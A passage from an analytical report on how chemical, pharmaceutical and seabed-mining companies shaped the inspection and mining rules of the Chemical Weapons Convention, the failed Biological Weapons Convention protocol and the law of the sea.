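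Governments then cut the proposal back. The US government favored it at first, but became concerned that foreign inspectors could make routine visits to highly sensitive military facilities that produced or stored treaty-controlled chemicals. US negotiators therefore narrowed the definition of the facilities covered. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition because they feared that inspections would hurt their young chemical industries.

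By 1992, some delegations wanted a "deep and narrow" system with thorough checks on a few plants, others wanted a "broad and shallow" one, and others wanted nothing beyond Schedule 3. Ten Western governments submitted a joint paper on "other relevant facilities" in May 1992, and 12 developing countries, including China, India, Iran and Mexico, submitted their own text on industry in June.

The chairman's compromise required broad declarations but allowed only light inspections. Every site above the thresholds for "other" facilities would be listed, but inspections of those sites would start only in the fourth year after the treaty took effect, unless the member states decided otherwise before then in the light of experience. Wagner reasoned that negotiators could not settle every practical question in advance, and that choosing the lowest common denominator would harm the treaty. The final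 system covered far more plants than the one under discussion before June 1991, although fewer than the industry had asked for.

### How much the manufacturers wrote

During the US debate on ratification, the CMA told the public that "we helped write the provisions". The White House repeated the phrase in *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, an undated campaign sheet from its Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both supported ratification and so had reason to exaggerate the industry's role.

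The evidence that manufacturers helped design the treaty is strongest for its procedures. The Office of Technology Assessment credited the Geneva industry forum with several provisions that limited how intrusive inspections could be and protected trade secrets, and it found that industry experts had helped shape the rules for inspecting commercial plants. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joseph Biden said that company representatives had helped design the short form that about 90 percent of the affected US companies would fill in.

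The committee and industry discussed mixtures containing low concentrations of listed chemicals in June 1991, and the finished treaty required its members to agree on an exemption for them. By 1997 the members were considering exempting mixtures with less than 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical, which would free most makers of soap and cosmetics from any duty. This sequence is consistent with industry influence, but officials who considered soap factories might have reached the same rule on their own.

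The companies had less influence on the scope of the treaty. Governments were already working on how to define "capable facilities" before the industry made its proposal in June 1991, and Belgium had submitted a paper on the subject on 29 May. The chairman wrote that the section on Schedule 3 reflected the essence of the paper from the 12 developing countries. That section placed no duties on companies that only used Schedule 3 chemicals, and it set an inspection threshold near the high end of the figures under discussion. When he explained how he filled the last gaps in the industry rules, the chairman credited an Australian and a Swedish diplomat, the same 12 countries and many private consultations, but no trade association.

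Governments also had their own reasons for managed access. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that although US negotiators often spoke about commercial secrets, protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem in the talks. The United States would probably have insisted on something like managed access even if no chemical company had asked for it.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association spoke for the large producers. About 230 US companies specialized in making chemicals to order, generally with fewer than 100 employees, and most small firms lacked the staff to follow the talks. The US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the new treaty in early 1993, but only 110 came.

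The record does not support the claim that industry captured the drafting. The protections that industry won left inspectors with other ways to check compliance, and its largest proposal would have strengthened the treaty more than governments allowed. The thresholds are the weakest part of the system, since a plant can make 199 tonnes of phosgene a year and never receive a routine visit. According to the available drafting record, governments settled on that threshold in a bargain among themselves, and there is no sign that companies demanded it.

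The outcome was very different when negotiators later tried to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons, because drug makers fought them.

### The fight in the Senate

The treaty reached the Senate with broad business support. *Business backs the CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, listed as supporters senior executives from Dow, DuPont, Monsanto, Union Carbide and other companies, and trade associations for makers of synthetic chemicals, drugs and biotechnology. They also had a financial reason to support the treaty, because its members would restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) estimated that US companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected it.

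Opponents of the treaty drew attention to companies outside the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 15 April 1997, the chairman, Jesse Helms, pointed out that the CMA had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He quoted former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had argued that big companies get along with big government and that their skill in dealing with regulators makes it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market. Rumsfeld's argument closely resembles George Stigler's theory that industries welcome rules that keep competitors out.

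Some of the companies that testified had probably misunderstood their duties under the treaty. Wayne Spears, whose plastic pipe fittings company employed more than 1,000 people, said he would postpone an expansion because he did not know what he would have to report. The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock wrote that reporting on chemicals such as chlorine, hydrogen and ammonia could cost it $500,000 a year. In response to such fears, Biden said the treaty exempted oil refineries and plastics makers. The three chemicals the refiner named are also inorganic and do not appear on the treaty's schedules.

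Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, raised a more serious objection. His company made no scheduled chemicals but would have to declare itself as an "other" facility. He did not consider the declaration unduly burdensome, but he worried that an inspector watching a reactor could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time.

Makers of bulk chemicals had less to fear from inspections, Johnson explained, because they could license their processes from others or find them in the literature. They competed on scale and location. Specialty producers made small batches in shared equipment, and their only advantage was private know-how. Flexible batch plants are also a plausible place to hide illegal production, so some of the plants that most need inspection also have the most to lose from it.

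The treaty addressed Johnson's concern by keeping visits to "other" facilities short and rare and by using managed access. The administration expected about 1,800 US companies to declare such facilities and about 100 to declare Schedule 3 production. If each company had one site, the national limit of 20 visits a year would give each site about a one in 95 chance of inspection annually. Even so, Sterling Chemicals expected to spend $200,000 to $300,000 just to prepare for a visit.

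These figures also weaken Rumsfeld's argument. According to the administration, about 1,800 of the 2,000 affected companies would do little more than tick a box, and many of the roughly 140 most likely to face detailed reports and routine inspections were CMA members. A rule that places its heaviest duties on the companies that asked for it is a poor barrier to entry, although a small firm would find any given duty harder to manage. The counts came from supporters of the treaty, and earlier official estimates were much higher. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment reported preliminary estimates of at least 10,000 US plants above the threshold for ordinary organic chemicals. Later exemptions, such as those for plastics and chemicals made by biological processes, probably explain part of the drop.

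The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and attached 28 conditions.

### The US implementing law and inspections today

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, met several of the industry's requests. It requires inspectors to get the owner's consent or a warrant, requires the government to keep companies' confidential reports out of public records, and lets companies sue the United States for losses that inspectors cause.

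Other clauses went further and weakened the treaty. The US president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty gives no state a right to refuse. Inspectors may not send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad, which limits independent analysis. The act also narrowed the group of companies that must report mixtures containing listed chemicals. Other governments can cite these exceptions to justify their own.

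The law and its regulations took so long that the United States did not declare its chemical industry until 2000, three years late. In the meantime, inspectors visited plants in other countries but not American commercial plants, the kind of unequal burden that the industry's 1991 proposal had tried to avoid.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague now carries out the inspections for 193 member states. A routine visit begins with a briefing by plant staff. The inspectors then tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and check for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They give the host their preliminary findings before they leave the country.

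In 2019, the last year before the Covid-19 pandemic restricted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 at "other" facilities. About 70 percent were in this last category, which manufacturers had pressed negotiators to include. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so chemical companies have faced only routine inspections under it.

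## The failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention: drug and biotechnology firms resist visits

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of disease agents and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it has never had inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add them. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the leading trade association of US drug companies, opposed the draft's provision for visits to plants that nobody suspected of a violation. In July 2001 the US government rejected the whole draft.

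### Why the convention had no inspections

Many governments in 1972 thought biological weapons had little military value, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (August 2000), a paper by Klotz, Chevrier and other drug industry and arms control specialists. The drafters also followed the practice of the time and left enforcement to the UN Security Council. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the Council, but any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found only one case that came close to this procedure, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-destroying insect from an aircraft. Consultations did not settle the matter, and no inspectors investigated on site.

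Some members violated the convention. In 1979 an accident at a facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk caused dozens of anthrax cases, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons program, and defectors said it employed more than 65,000 people at over 50 sites. Iraq, which had signed in 1972, admitted in 1995 that it had turned several agents into weapons. Both countries disguised the work as commercial activity, so drug and vaccine plants were obvious places to inspect.

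In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports on high-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but by the end of the century only 75 states had ever sent one. Government experts studied 21 possible ways to check compliance in 1992 and 1993. A 1994 conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to every member, to draft a binding protocol. Its mandate required negotiators to protect commercial secrets and avoid harm to industry.

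The group's draft had three main parts. States would declare each year the facilities most suited to weapons work, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories. Inspectors could carry out challenge investigations, similar to the chemical treaty's inspections of that kind. They could also make non-challenge visits, without any accusation, to clarify a declaration or encourage accurate ones.

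### Why a fermenter is harder to inspect than a chemical reactor

Tucker (1998) wrote in *Strengthening the BWC* that an army needs tons of sarin or mustard gas, and therefore a large plant, while a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria make an effective weapon because the bacteria multiply inside the victim. A 50-litre fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks, so its owner would not need a stockpile. Tonnage thresholds like those used to select chemical plants for inspection would therefore miss the most dangerous biological work.

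Inspectors can learn little from the equipment, since the same fermenters make antibiotics, vaccines, yogurt and beer. Even the product can be ambiguous. A company that makes a vaccine against botulinum toxin first produces a large amount of the toxin and inactivates it with formaldehyde only late in the process, so an inspector who arrived before that step would find active toxin in a legitimate plant.

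Britain told the Ad Hoc Group in 1995 that counting agents and equipment would not work and that inspectors would have to judge whether a site's account of its activities was consistent and plausible. That judgment depends on reading records and questioning staff, the access companies most dislike giving.

Drug companies also have more to lose from a leak than makers of bulk chemicals. Tucker cites an estimate of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin. Unlike a chemical sample, a living sample contains the means of making the product, and a thief can grow more of it. In a 1999 law, the US Congress acknowledged that one bacterial strain could represent a large share of a company's investment.

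Will Carpenter, the chemical manufacturers' representative in the earlier talks, later estimated that if monitoring a nuclear treaty had a difficulty of one, monitoring a chemical weapons treaty would rate between 10 and 100 and a biological weapons treaty between 100 and 1,000.

### What PhRMA accepted and what it opposed

PhRMA's executive committee endorsed the convention's aims in May 1996 and agreed that a protocol could help to reduce the threat. A white paper then set out the association's terms:

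- Inspectors should enter a plant only after an allegation that it had violated the convention.
- Three-quarters of the new organization's governing council should have to approve each inspection, on the basis of probable cause.
- Managed access should apply to every inspection, and the company should have the final say on what counted as proprietary.
- Inspectors should be qualified, and the inspected state should be able to reject individuals.

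PhRMA's voting rule, which negotiators called a "green light", would have required a three-quarters vote to start an inspection, whereas the chemical treaty requires one to stop a challenge inspection. The chemical treaty's Executive Council has 41 members, so three-quarters is 31 votes. On a council of the same size, 11 unwilling members could have prevented an inspection under PhRMA's rule. The US government proposed a simple majority in January 1998, which would have been 21 votes.

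PhRMA rejected non-challenge visits because it thought they had little chance of detecting or deterring a violation, while the plant would face large costs, bad publicity and possible loss of secrets. Gillian Woollett, its senior official on the subject, also objected to visits meant only to clarify a declaration. She argued that an unfounded allegation could badly damage a company's reputation, so a state should need a legitimate case to request a visit. The association feared that hostile governments would ask for such visits to harass US companies or spy on them.

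These fears had grown after Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994, under a 1992 agreement that let Russia, Britain and the United States visit each other's suspect sites. The State Department coordinated the visit badly, which left drug companies warier of foreign inspectors. British and American teams had meanwhile met refusals at sensitive Russian sites, and the three governments had abandoned the arrangement by 1996. The Pfizer visit was a fair reason to distrust the State Department's preparation, but it was weaker evidence against the protocol, because it took place before the Ad Hoc Group existed and followed none of the rules the group later drafted.

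By August 2000 the association had found some common ground with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that campaigned for strong verification. The paper by Klotz and colleagues had authors from both organizations, including employees of Merck and Glaxo Wellcome. Both sides supported annual declarations, challenge investigations and managed access. They still disagreed about non-challenge visits, which FAS considered essential to an effective protocol. Industry believed the risk to secrets and reputations outweighed the visits' value.

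The two groups also agreed on what the US law carrying out the protocol should contain. Plant managers, not government officials, would decide what inspectors could see at private sites. Companies would help prepare the declarations about their own plants and would have to approve them. They could comment on proposed inspectors, and everyone taking part in a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement based on ordinary commercial practice.

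Managers know best which facts are confidential and what substitute evidence would answer an inspector's question, but the same rule would also have given discretion to the manager of a plant that was hiding something. The draft's main safeguard required the inspected state to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors in another way. Under the joint proposal, the state would still have had this duty, but the company would have controlled access to the information needed to fulfill it.

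### The case for visits without an accusation

The fullest replies to the industry came from researchers at the University of Bradford in England, who followed the talks closely and favored a strong protocol. Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, argued that a system with only challenge investigations would set too high a threshold, because governments would hesitate to make a formal accusation. Inspections would then be rare, and a state could file false declarations with little risk.

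PhRMA's strongest argument was that a competent violator would avoid declared plants. US officials made the same point, and the European Union partly conceded it in a 1996 paper, writing that a visit was unlikely to uncover concrete evidence of weapons work. The EU instead expected visits to reveal inconsistencies, such as staff giving conflicting accounts of how they used equipment. Experience in Iraq supports this, since UN inspectors there checked records and discovered that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported bacterial growth medium. However, Iraq had been defeated and could not refuse the inspectors' powers, and nobody proposed similar powers for the protocol.

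In *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, another Bradford paper from 1998, Dando took up an argument by Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). MacEachin reasoned that without visits, the best cover for a weapons program would be a legitimate program. If inspectors might visit any declared plant, a violator would have to move the work to a secret site. There the violator would have to hide every sign of microbiology, not only its purpose, because the site's existence would itself be suspicious. On this view, a visit that finds nothing can still be useful because it makes cheating elsewhere harder.

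Visits might also protect honest companies. If inspectors come only after an accusation, their arrival is damaging news, whereas random selection casts no suspicion on a plant. Pearson added that inspectors who had seen ordinary laboratories in many countries would be less likely to mistake unfamiliar practices for violations. The inspectorate would need staff on call for investigations anyway, so using them for visits in the meantime would cost little.

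Dando thought the protocol would burden industry less than firms feared, largely because it would require few declarations and visits. Surveys by several governments suggested that a developed country would declare tens of facilities, not hundreds. The 1998 draft exempted plants that used their fermenters only to make food, drink, soap or cosmetics, and much of its declaration form consisted of yes-or-no questions. Dando estimated 1,600 to 3,200 declared sites worldwide and about 80 visits a year to sites other than biodefence laboratories, or one per country every two years. With 2,500 sites, each would be visited about once in 30 years on average. Countries with large drug industries would have received more visits than average, depending on how the protocol distributed them.

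Pearson went too far in claiming that visits should pose no risk to proprietary information. Dando accepted that a company could still lose secrets in an extreme case, but replied that drug makers already ran that risk under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits a challenge inspection at any site, including a drug factory. He also interviewed scientists in the US industry and found that they knew little about the talks but supported stronger measures, especially if these built on existing controls. He concluded that factors other than trade secrets strongly influenced the industry's leaders. The paper does not report how many people he interviewed, so the interview evidence is suggestive at most.

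### Europe and the United States

Most European governments, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa wanted random visits. The United States, Japan and Russia opposed them, and Russia resisted intrusive inspection in general. The companies were less divided than their governments. European, US and Japanese industry groups issued a joint position on the protocol, and Britain reported that industry had an overriding preference for full-time professional inspectors, who seemed less likely to leak information.

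Governments treated their companies differently. In May 1998 Britain organized a meeting in Brussels to explain the draft to European drug makers, and the European Federation of Biotechnology held another in Vienna. In Washington, PhRMA representatives met National Security Council staff in September 1997 and insisted that the government adopt a position that protected the industry. The administration settled its position the following January without consulting them. Tucker contrasted this with 1978, when US negotiators on chemical weapons asked chemical manufacturers for advice. He warned that the resulting hostility could prevent ratification in the Senate.

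### Practice visits

Several governments tested non-challenge visits during the protocol negotiations, and four of them reported their results to the Ad Hoc Group in July 1996.

Canada held a practice visit at one of its own defence research establishments. The visiting team found that comparing records was the best way to resolve apparent discrepancies, and concluded that well-designed declaration forms would be central to a successful visit.

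Britain and Brazil jointly visited the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo, a public institute that makes vaccines. Even in a short time, the team came to understand the site's work much better than it could have from the declaration alone. The team reported no harm to commercial interests and no undue inconvenience to staff.

An Australian team inspected a commercial biotechnology company to learn whether an inspection could verify a declaration, whether it might deter cheating and how much it would disrupt business. The inspectors saw only a random sample of production records. They concluded that such visits would significantly deter violations without interrupting production or endangering secrets.

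The results answer some of the industry's objections, though each has limits. Canada's site was military and Brazil's was public, so neither had as much to lose as a drug company. All the governments involved already favored some form of visit. Australia's conclusion about deterrence is the least secure, because a visit to a compliant plant cannot show whether inspectors would detect violations elsewhere. Britain also reported on a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility in January 1998.

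The United States had the largest drug industry and the most vocal objections. In 1999 Congress required the administration to hold practice inspections at American companies, government sites and universities, and then to weigh the benefits against the risks. According to CSIS, both the Clinton and Bush administrations ignored the law. As a result, no one tested PhRMA's warnings or the Bradford group's reassurances at an American drug plant.

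### How the visits changed from draft to draft

In July 1995 the group's papers described two kinds of non-challenge visit, one to check declarations and one to routinely inspect especially sensitive sites, such as military laboratories. A year later the European Union asked for only 24 hours' notice, so that a violator would have little time to hide evidence. By March 1997 the EU was also offering concessions to industry. Inspectors would go only to declared sites, a quota would limit their visits, and the visits would not be called "routine".

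Seven countries, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, proposed treaty language in July 1997 that separated random visits from visits to clarify an ambiguous declaration. The US proposal of January 1998 ruled out random visits. It offered voluntary visits instead, and a "reasonable number" of clarification visits that the host could not refuse.

Sweden suggested 50 random visits a year, ten for each of the world's five regional groups. Developing countries called equal quotas discriminatory and wanted the number of visits to depend on how many facilities a state declared, which would have sent most inspectors to the West.

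The July 1998 draft kept random visits but limited them tightly. A team could have no more than four or six people, with the number still in dispute, and could stay 48 hours unless both sides agreed to extend the visit. Hosts could cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict the angle from which inspectors viewed a room. Inspectors could have samples analyzed only if the company offered, and the company's own staff would do the analysis.

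In spring 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, replaced the remaining disputed passages with compromise wording. By then negotiators were calling random visits "transparency visits". Under Tóth's text, a four-person team would visit a plant for two days after giving two weeks' notice. The visit would open with a three-hour briefing by the host, followed by a two-hour tour.

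PhRMA did not get its main demand, since visits without an accusation stayed in the text. The limits on those visits steadily tightened, as PhRMA wanted, but the cause is harder to establish. The US departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce were also pressing for less intrusion, partly to protect military sites. Even Pearson, who wanted strong visits, had written in 1997 that random visits could achieve most of their purposes without short notice.

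### The US rejection

On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government would not accept the draft. CSIS groups the US objections into three. First, the draft relied on traditional arms control methods, which Washington thought could not establish compliance when the same materials served both peaceful and hostile purposes. Second, Washington objected that inspections would reveal sensitive defence information and companies' secrets. Third, it objected that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to attack export controls, including those of the Australia Group, about 30 governments that coordinate limits on trade in dangerous microbes and equipment.

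The government was seriously worried that declarations or visits might expose the secret research that the Defense Department and the CIA were running on defences against biological weapons. Six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that US defence researchers had developed a small bomb for spreading biological agents. The government said the work was purely defensive, but a former arms control official said it would look to the world like a secret violation.

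At the convention's review conference that autumn, the United States proposed voluntary national measures, such as criminal laws and codes of conduct for scientists. In the closing hours it also called for ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The chairman suspended the conference for a year, and in November 2002 members settled for annual meetings on a short list of topics that did not include inspections.

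### How much the drug companies were to blame

The companies helped weaken the plan by demanding managed access and a high bar for investigations, which added to the doubts of officials who already suspected that inspections would find nothing. PhRMA's position was awkward because it argued that visits would not work while asking for restrictions that made them less likely to work.

Its influence on the final decision looks smaller. US agencies could not agree on a negotiating position for the first three years of the talks, and the Pentagon believed throughout that nobody could verify the convention. The objection about export controls had nothing to do with PhRMA, whose white paper left trade and technology transfer entirely to governments. Other governments' demands were also obstacles. Russia wanted to narrow the convention's general ban to defined agents and quantities, and Pakistan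 wanted zones that inspectors could not enter at all. At one point the draft contained as many as 3,200 disputed passages.

By the tests for capture that Carpenter and Moss proposed, the industry acted deliberately and the text changed in its favor. But the military's objections suggest that the government would probably have refused the protocol even without pressure from companies. Any industry can be expected to argue for less regulation. The government had to decide how much weight that argument deserved, and it declined to run the trials it needed to find out. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the government.

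### The 2004 plan for trial inspections

Some industry scientists thought the protocol's visits were too weak. In March and June 2004 CSIS brought together 14 experts with long careers in drug and biotechnology companies, including former staff of Merck, GlaxoSmithKline and Monsanto. Two had inspected weapons sites in Iraq. The group refined a plan for routine inspections that industry experts had first worked out at the Henry L. Stimson Center, another Washington institute. It also designed trials to test the plan.

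| | Chairman's draft protocol, 2001 | Industry experts' plan, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration before the visit | Extensive | Minimal, such as products and quantities |
| Notice | Two weeks | One week |
| Team | Four inspectors | Six to eight inspectors |
| Length of visit | Two days | About five days, longer if needed |
| First tour of the site | Two hours | At least one day |
| Samples | On request, as a last resort | One of the final product, others as a last resort |

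The experts wanted longer visits because they feared an inconclusive result. A small team on a short visit might report that a plant could make biological weapons and that the team couldn't rule out that it was doing so. Such a report would fail to catch a violator and would leave an honest company under suspicion. Longer visits would give inspectors enough time to resolve their questions before leaving.

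Inspectors would look for anything that did not fit normal scientific or business practice. They would tour the plant, examine its collection of microbial strains, read documents, interview staff and check each source against the others. A plant making one product under strict quality rules keeps cross-referenced records, so a false story would have to match all of them. Companies could black out confidential details unrelated to the convention. The experts counted 16 features that the procedure shared with US Food and Drug Administration inspections, which drug companies already accept.

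For development laboratories, the group proposed a threshold of 10 trillion dangerous microbial cells grown in total, roughly what a 10-litre fermenter can hold. Because the threshold would apply to the total, a laboratory could not avoid inspection by growing many small batches.

The trials would start at manufacturing plants, which are easier to judge, and then move to development sites. In later, harder rounds, organizers would get the host's permission to plant false evidence of weapons work or ask managers to refuse access, to see whether inspectors could cope. This would have tested inspectors' ability to detect weapons work, which visits to honest plants cannot do. Host companies could remain anonymous and review the report before publication.

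The experts spoke for themselves and not for their former employers, and several had retired. They were unusually useful advisers because they knew the industry but had less stake in the outcome. However, they could not commit any company to take part. One of them, James Poupard, said US companies had "nothing to gain and everything to lose" by hosting a trial. Another, George Pierce, thought the industry's representatives were in denial about the prospect of inspections. CSIS found that neither the government nor the trade associations were inclined to go ahead.

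### The talks in 2026

The convention still has no inspectorate and no binding system of declarations or visits. In December 2022 its members created a working group to consider compliance and verification, among other subjects, and asked it to finish before the next review conference, due by 2027. The group works by consensus and has not produced a verification system.

The United States, whose objections ended the earlier talks, has since changed its public position. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain where the system would get its data. The companies that resisted visits in the 1990s still hold much of the relevant information, such as production records and strain collections.

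## The law of the sea: mining companies and the rules for the deep seabed

In the law of the sea talks, mining companies held most of the facts about the ocean floor beyond national waters, which belonged to nobody, whereas drug companies in the biological weapons talks held facts about their own plants. Potato-sized lumps of ore called polymetallic nodules lie on this ocean floor at depths of 4 to 6 kilometers, according to TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor*. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The British ship HMS Challenger found the first nodules in 1873. The main field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

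In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that states treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of humankind, so that the first country to reach it could not claim it. A UN conference worked on that idea, and on the rest of the law of the sea, from 1973 to 1982.

### What the mining consortia knew

Seabed mining was too costly and uncertain for one company, so large firms formed international consortia in the 1970s. Four of them had US members, including the copper producer Kennecott, US Steel and the defense contractor Lockheed. In 1978 one consortium raised several hundred tonnes of nodules from about five kilometers down. The companies knew where the nodules lay thickest, how much metal they held, which equipment worked and what it cost. France, Japan and the Soviet Union had their own survey programs, but most delegations had no data of their own to compare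 with the companies' figures.

In 1974 the CIA lifted part of a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship that Howard Hughes had supposedly built for seabed mining. The cover story had seemed believable, which shows how little outsiders knew about seabed mining. In the same year an American company, Deepsea Ventures, wrote to the US secretary of state to claim exclusive rights to about 60,000 square kilometers of the Pacific floor, but the government did not endorse the claim.

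The conference found a way to estimate how much a mine could afford to pay without having to trust the mining companies' figures. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with US government funding, published a cost model of a seabed mine in 1978. Delegates from rich and poor countries used it to test each other's proposals, and it helped them see that large early fees could make a project unviable even if it could easily pay a share of its later profits. The model was only a partial solution because the companies kept their actual costs private, so it relied on outside estimates.

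### The provisions that companies fought

Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in December 1982, covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It created the International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, to control mining there. Many developing countries had wanted only the Authority to mine, while industrial countries insisted on access for private firms. Under the compromise, an applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines and hand over the survey data it had paid for. The Authority would give the applicant one half and reserve the other for potential competitors, either developing countries or the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise.

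Article 151 limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. For the first year of seabed mining, the limit equaled five years of past growth in world nickel consumption plus 60 percent of the growth expected in that year. If consumption started at 800,000 tonnes and grew by 3 percent a year, five years' growth would be about 127,000 tonnes and 60 percent of the next year's growth about 17,000, for a limit of 144,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had first claim on 38,000 tonnes, which would leave about 106,000 for all other miners together, enough for fewer than three mines producing 38,000 tonnes each. A company that had spent years on exploration might then fail to get permission to produce.

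An annex to the convention also required each contractor to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market. Developing countries with their own contracts had a similar right. Each contractor had to get the same promise from its suppliers, some of which had no interest in seabed mining and might refuse to sell to the contractor on those terms.

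The Enterprise would start with large advantages. Member states would lend it half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its loans for the other half, and it could skip payments to the Authority for up to ten years. Private contractors would pay $1 million a year before they produced anything, then a charge on output, either alone or with a share of their profits. Fifteen years after mining began, a conference could rewrite the system by a three-quarters majority and bind countries that had voted against the change. The United States would have no guaranteed seat on the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body.

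The companies still secured private access, and a resolution adopted with the convention gave priority to "pioneer investors" that had spent at least $30 million on seabed work before 1983. The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, and covered four private groups identified only by the nationality of their members.

### The US Congress and the refusal to sign

The companies also worked through Congress. In 1971 a senator introduced a bill drafted by the American Mining Congress, the industry's trade association. The bill would have licensed US firms to mine and compensated them if a later treaty reduced the value of their investment. Congress debated versions of it for nine years.

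The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 gave the companies part of what they wanted. It let the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license US citizens to explore and later mine the international seabed. It also declared that any treaty the United States joined should let license holders continue without significant new economic burdens. However, it offered no compensation and barred commercial mining before 1988 to leave time for a treaty. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan soon passed similar laws.

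Ronald Reagan's administration ordered a review of the draft convention in March 1981, when the conference was close to finishing it. In January 1982 Reagan objected to parts of the seabed rules, including the forced sale of private technology. The conference adopted the convention that April by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against, and in July Reagan announced that he would not sign.

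Reagan's objections closely matched the companies' complaints, and mining executives had advised the US delegation for years. But his administration also objected on principle to an international body that planned production and could bind the United States without its consent, so it is hard to credit the companies with his decision not to sign. The refusal did not lead to a mine either. NOAA issued four exploration licenses in 1984, but metal prices stayed low, and banks had little reason to finance a mine whose legal title most of the world disputed.

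### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By late 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to take effect a year later, but almost no industrial country had joined. UN Secretaries-General had been holding informal talks on Part XI since 1990. The resulting Implementation Agreement, adopted in July 1994, overrides the convention wherever the two conflict.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
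|---|---|---|
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling; limits on subsidies taken from trade law |
| Technology | Compulsory sale to the Enterprise and developing countries | Purchase on the open market or through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts with joint ventures and has the same obligations as other contractors |
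| Payments | Detailed schedule, with $1 million a year before production | Schedule removed; rates should resemble those for mining on land |
| Later changes | Review conference could bind states that objected | That power removed |
| The Council | No guaranteed US seat | A seat for the largest economy; groups of states with shared interests can block decisions |

The changes met nearly every objection the companies had raised, but by then the consortia had largely given up on mining. Governments had their own reasons to act, because without the industrial countries a seabed authority would have had little money and few miners to regulate.

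The result is mixed under Carpenter and Moss's tests. The production ceiling protected existing mines on land at the expense of nickel buyers, so removing it did not clearly harm the public. Weakening the Enterprise did hurt developing countries, which were supposed to benefit from the seabed through it. In 2026 the Enterprise has only an interim head, and RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), a blog post by seabed researchers in Potsdam, describes it as still in development.

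The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate never approved the convention. A Council seat is still reserved for the United States. When members elected Italy to the Council in July 2026, Italy agreed to step aside if the United States joined, according to the *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

### How contractors take part in writing the mining code

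The Authority adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000 and for two other types of deposit in 2010 and 2012. Since 2014 it has been drafting the remaining part of its mining code, the rules for commercial extraction. No one can mine under the Authority until it approves a mining plan, and it has not approved any.

Twenty-one companies and state bodies held exploration contracts in early 2026. These contractors report each year to the Legal and Technical Commission, 41 experts who advise the Council, and their environmental data go into a database called DeepData. In April 2026 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm listed in New York, submitted a decade of samples from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026).

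The Authority will use such data to set limits on noise, sediment plumes and other damage, so it depends on the firms it will regulate for its baseline. In July 2026 the commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council that some contractors had done excellent science, but that many had not explained how their studies would support an environmental assessment. Many had also spent much less than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, which speaks for deep-sea scientists, added that uneven sampling between contractors could leave considerable gaps.

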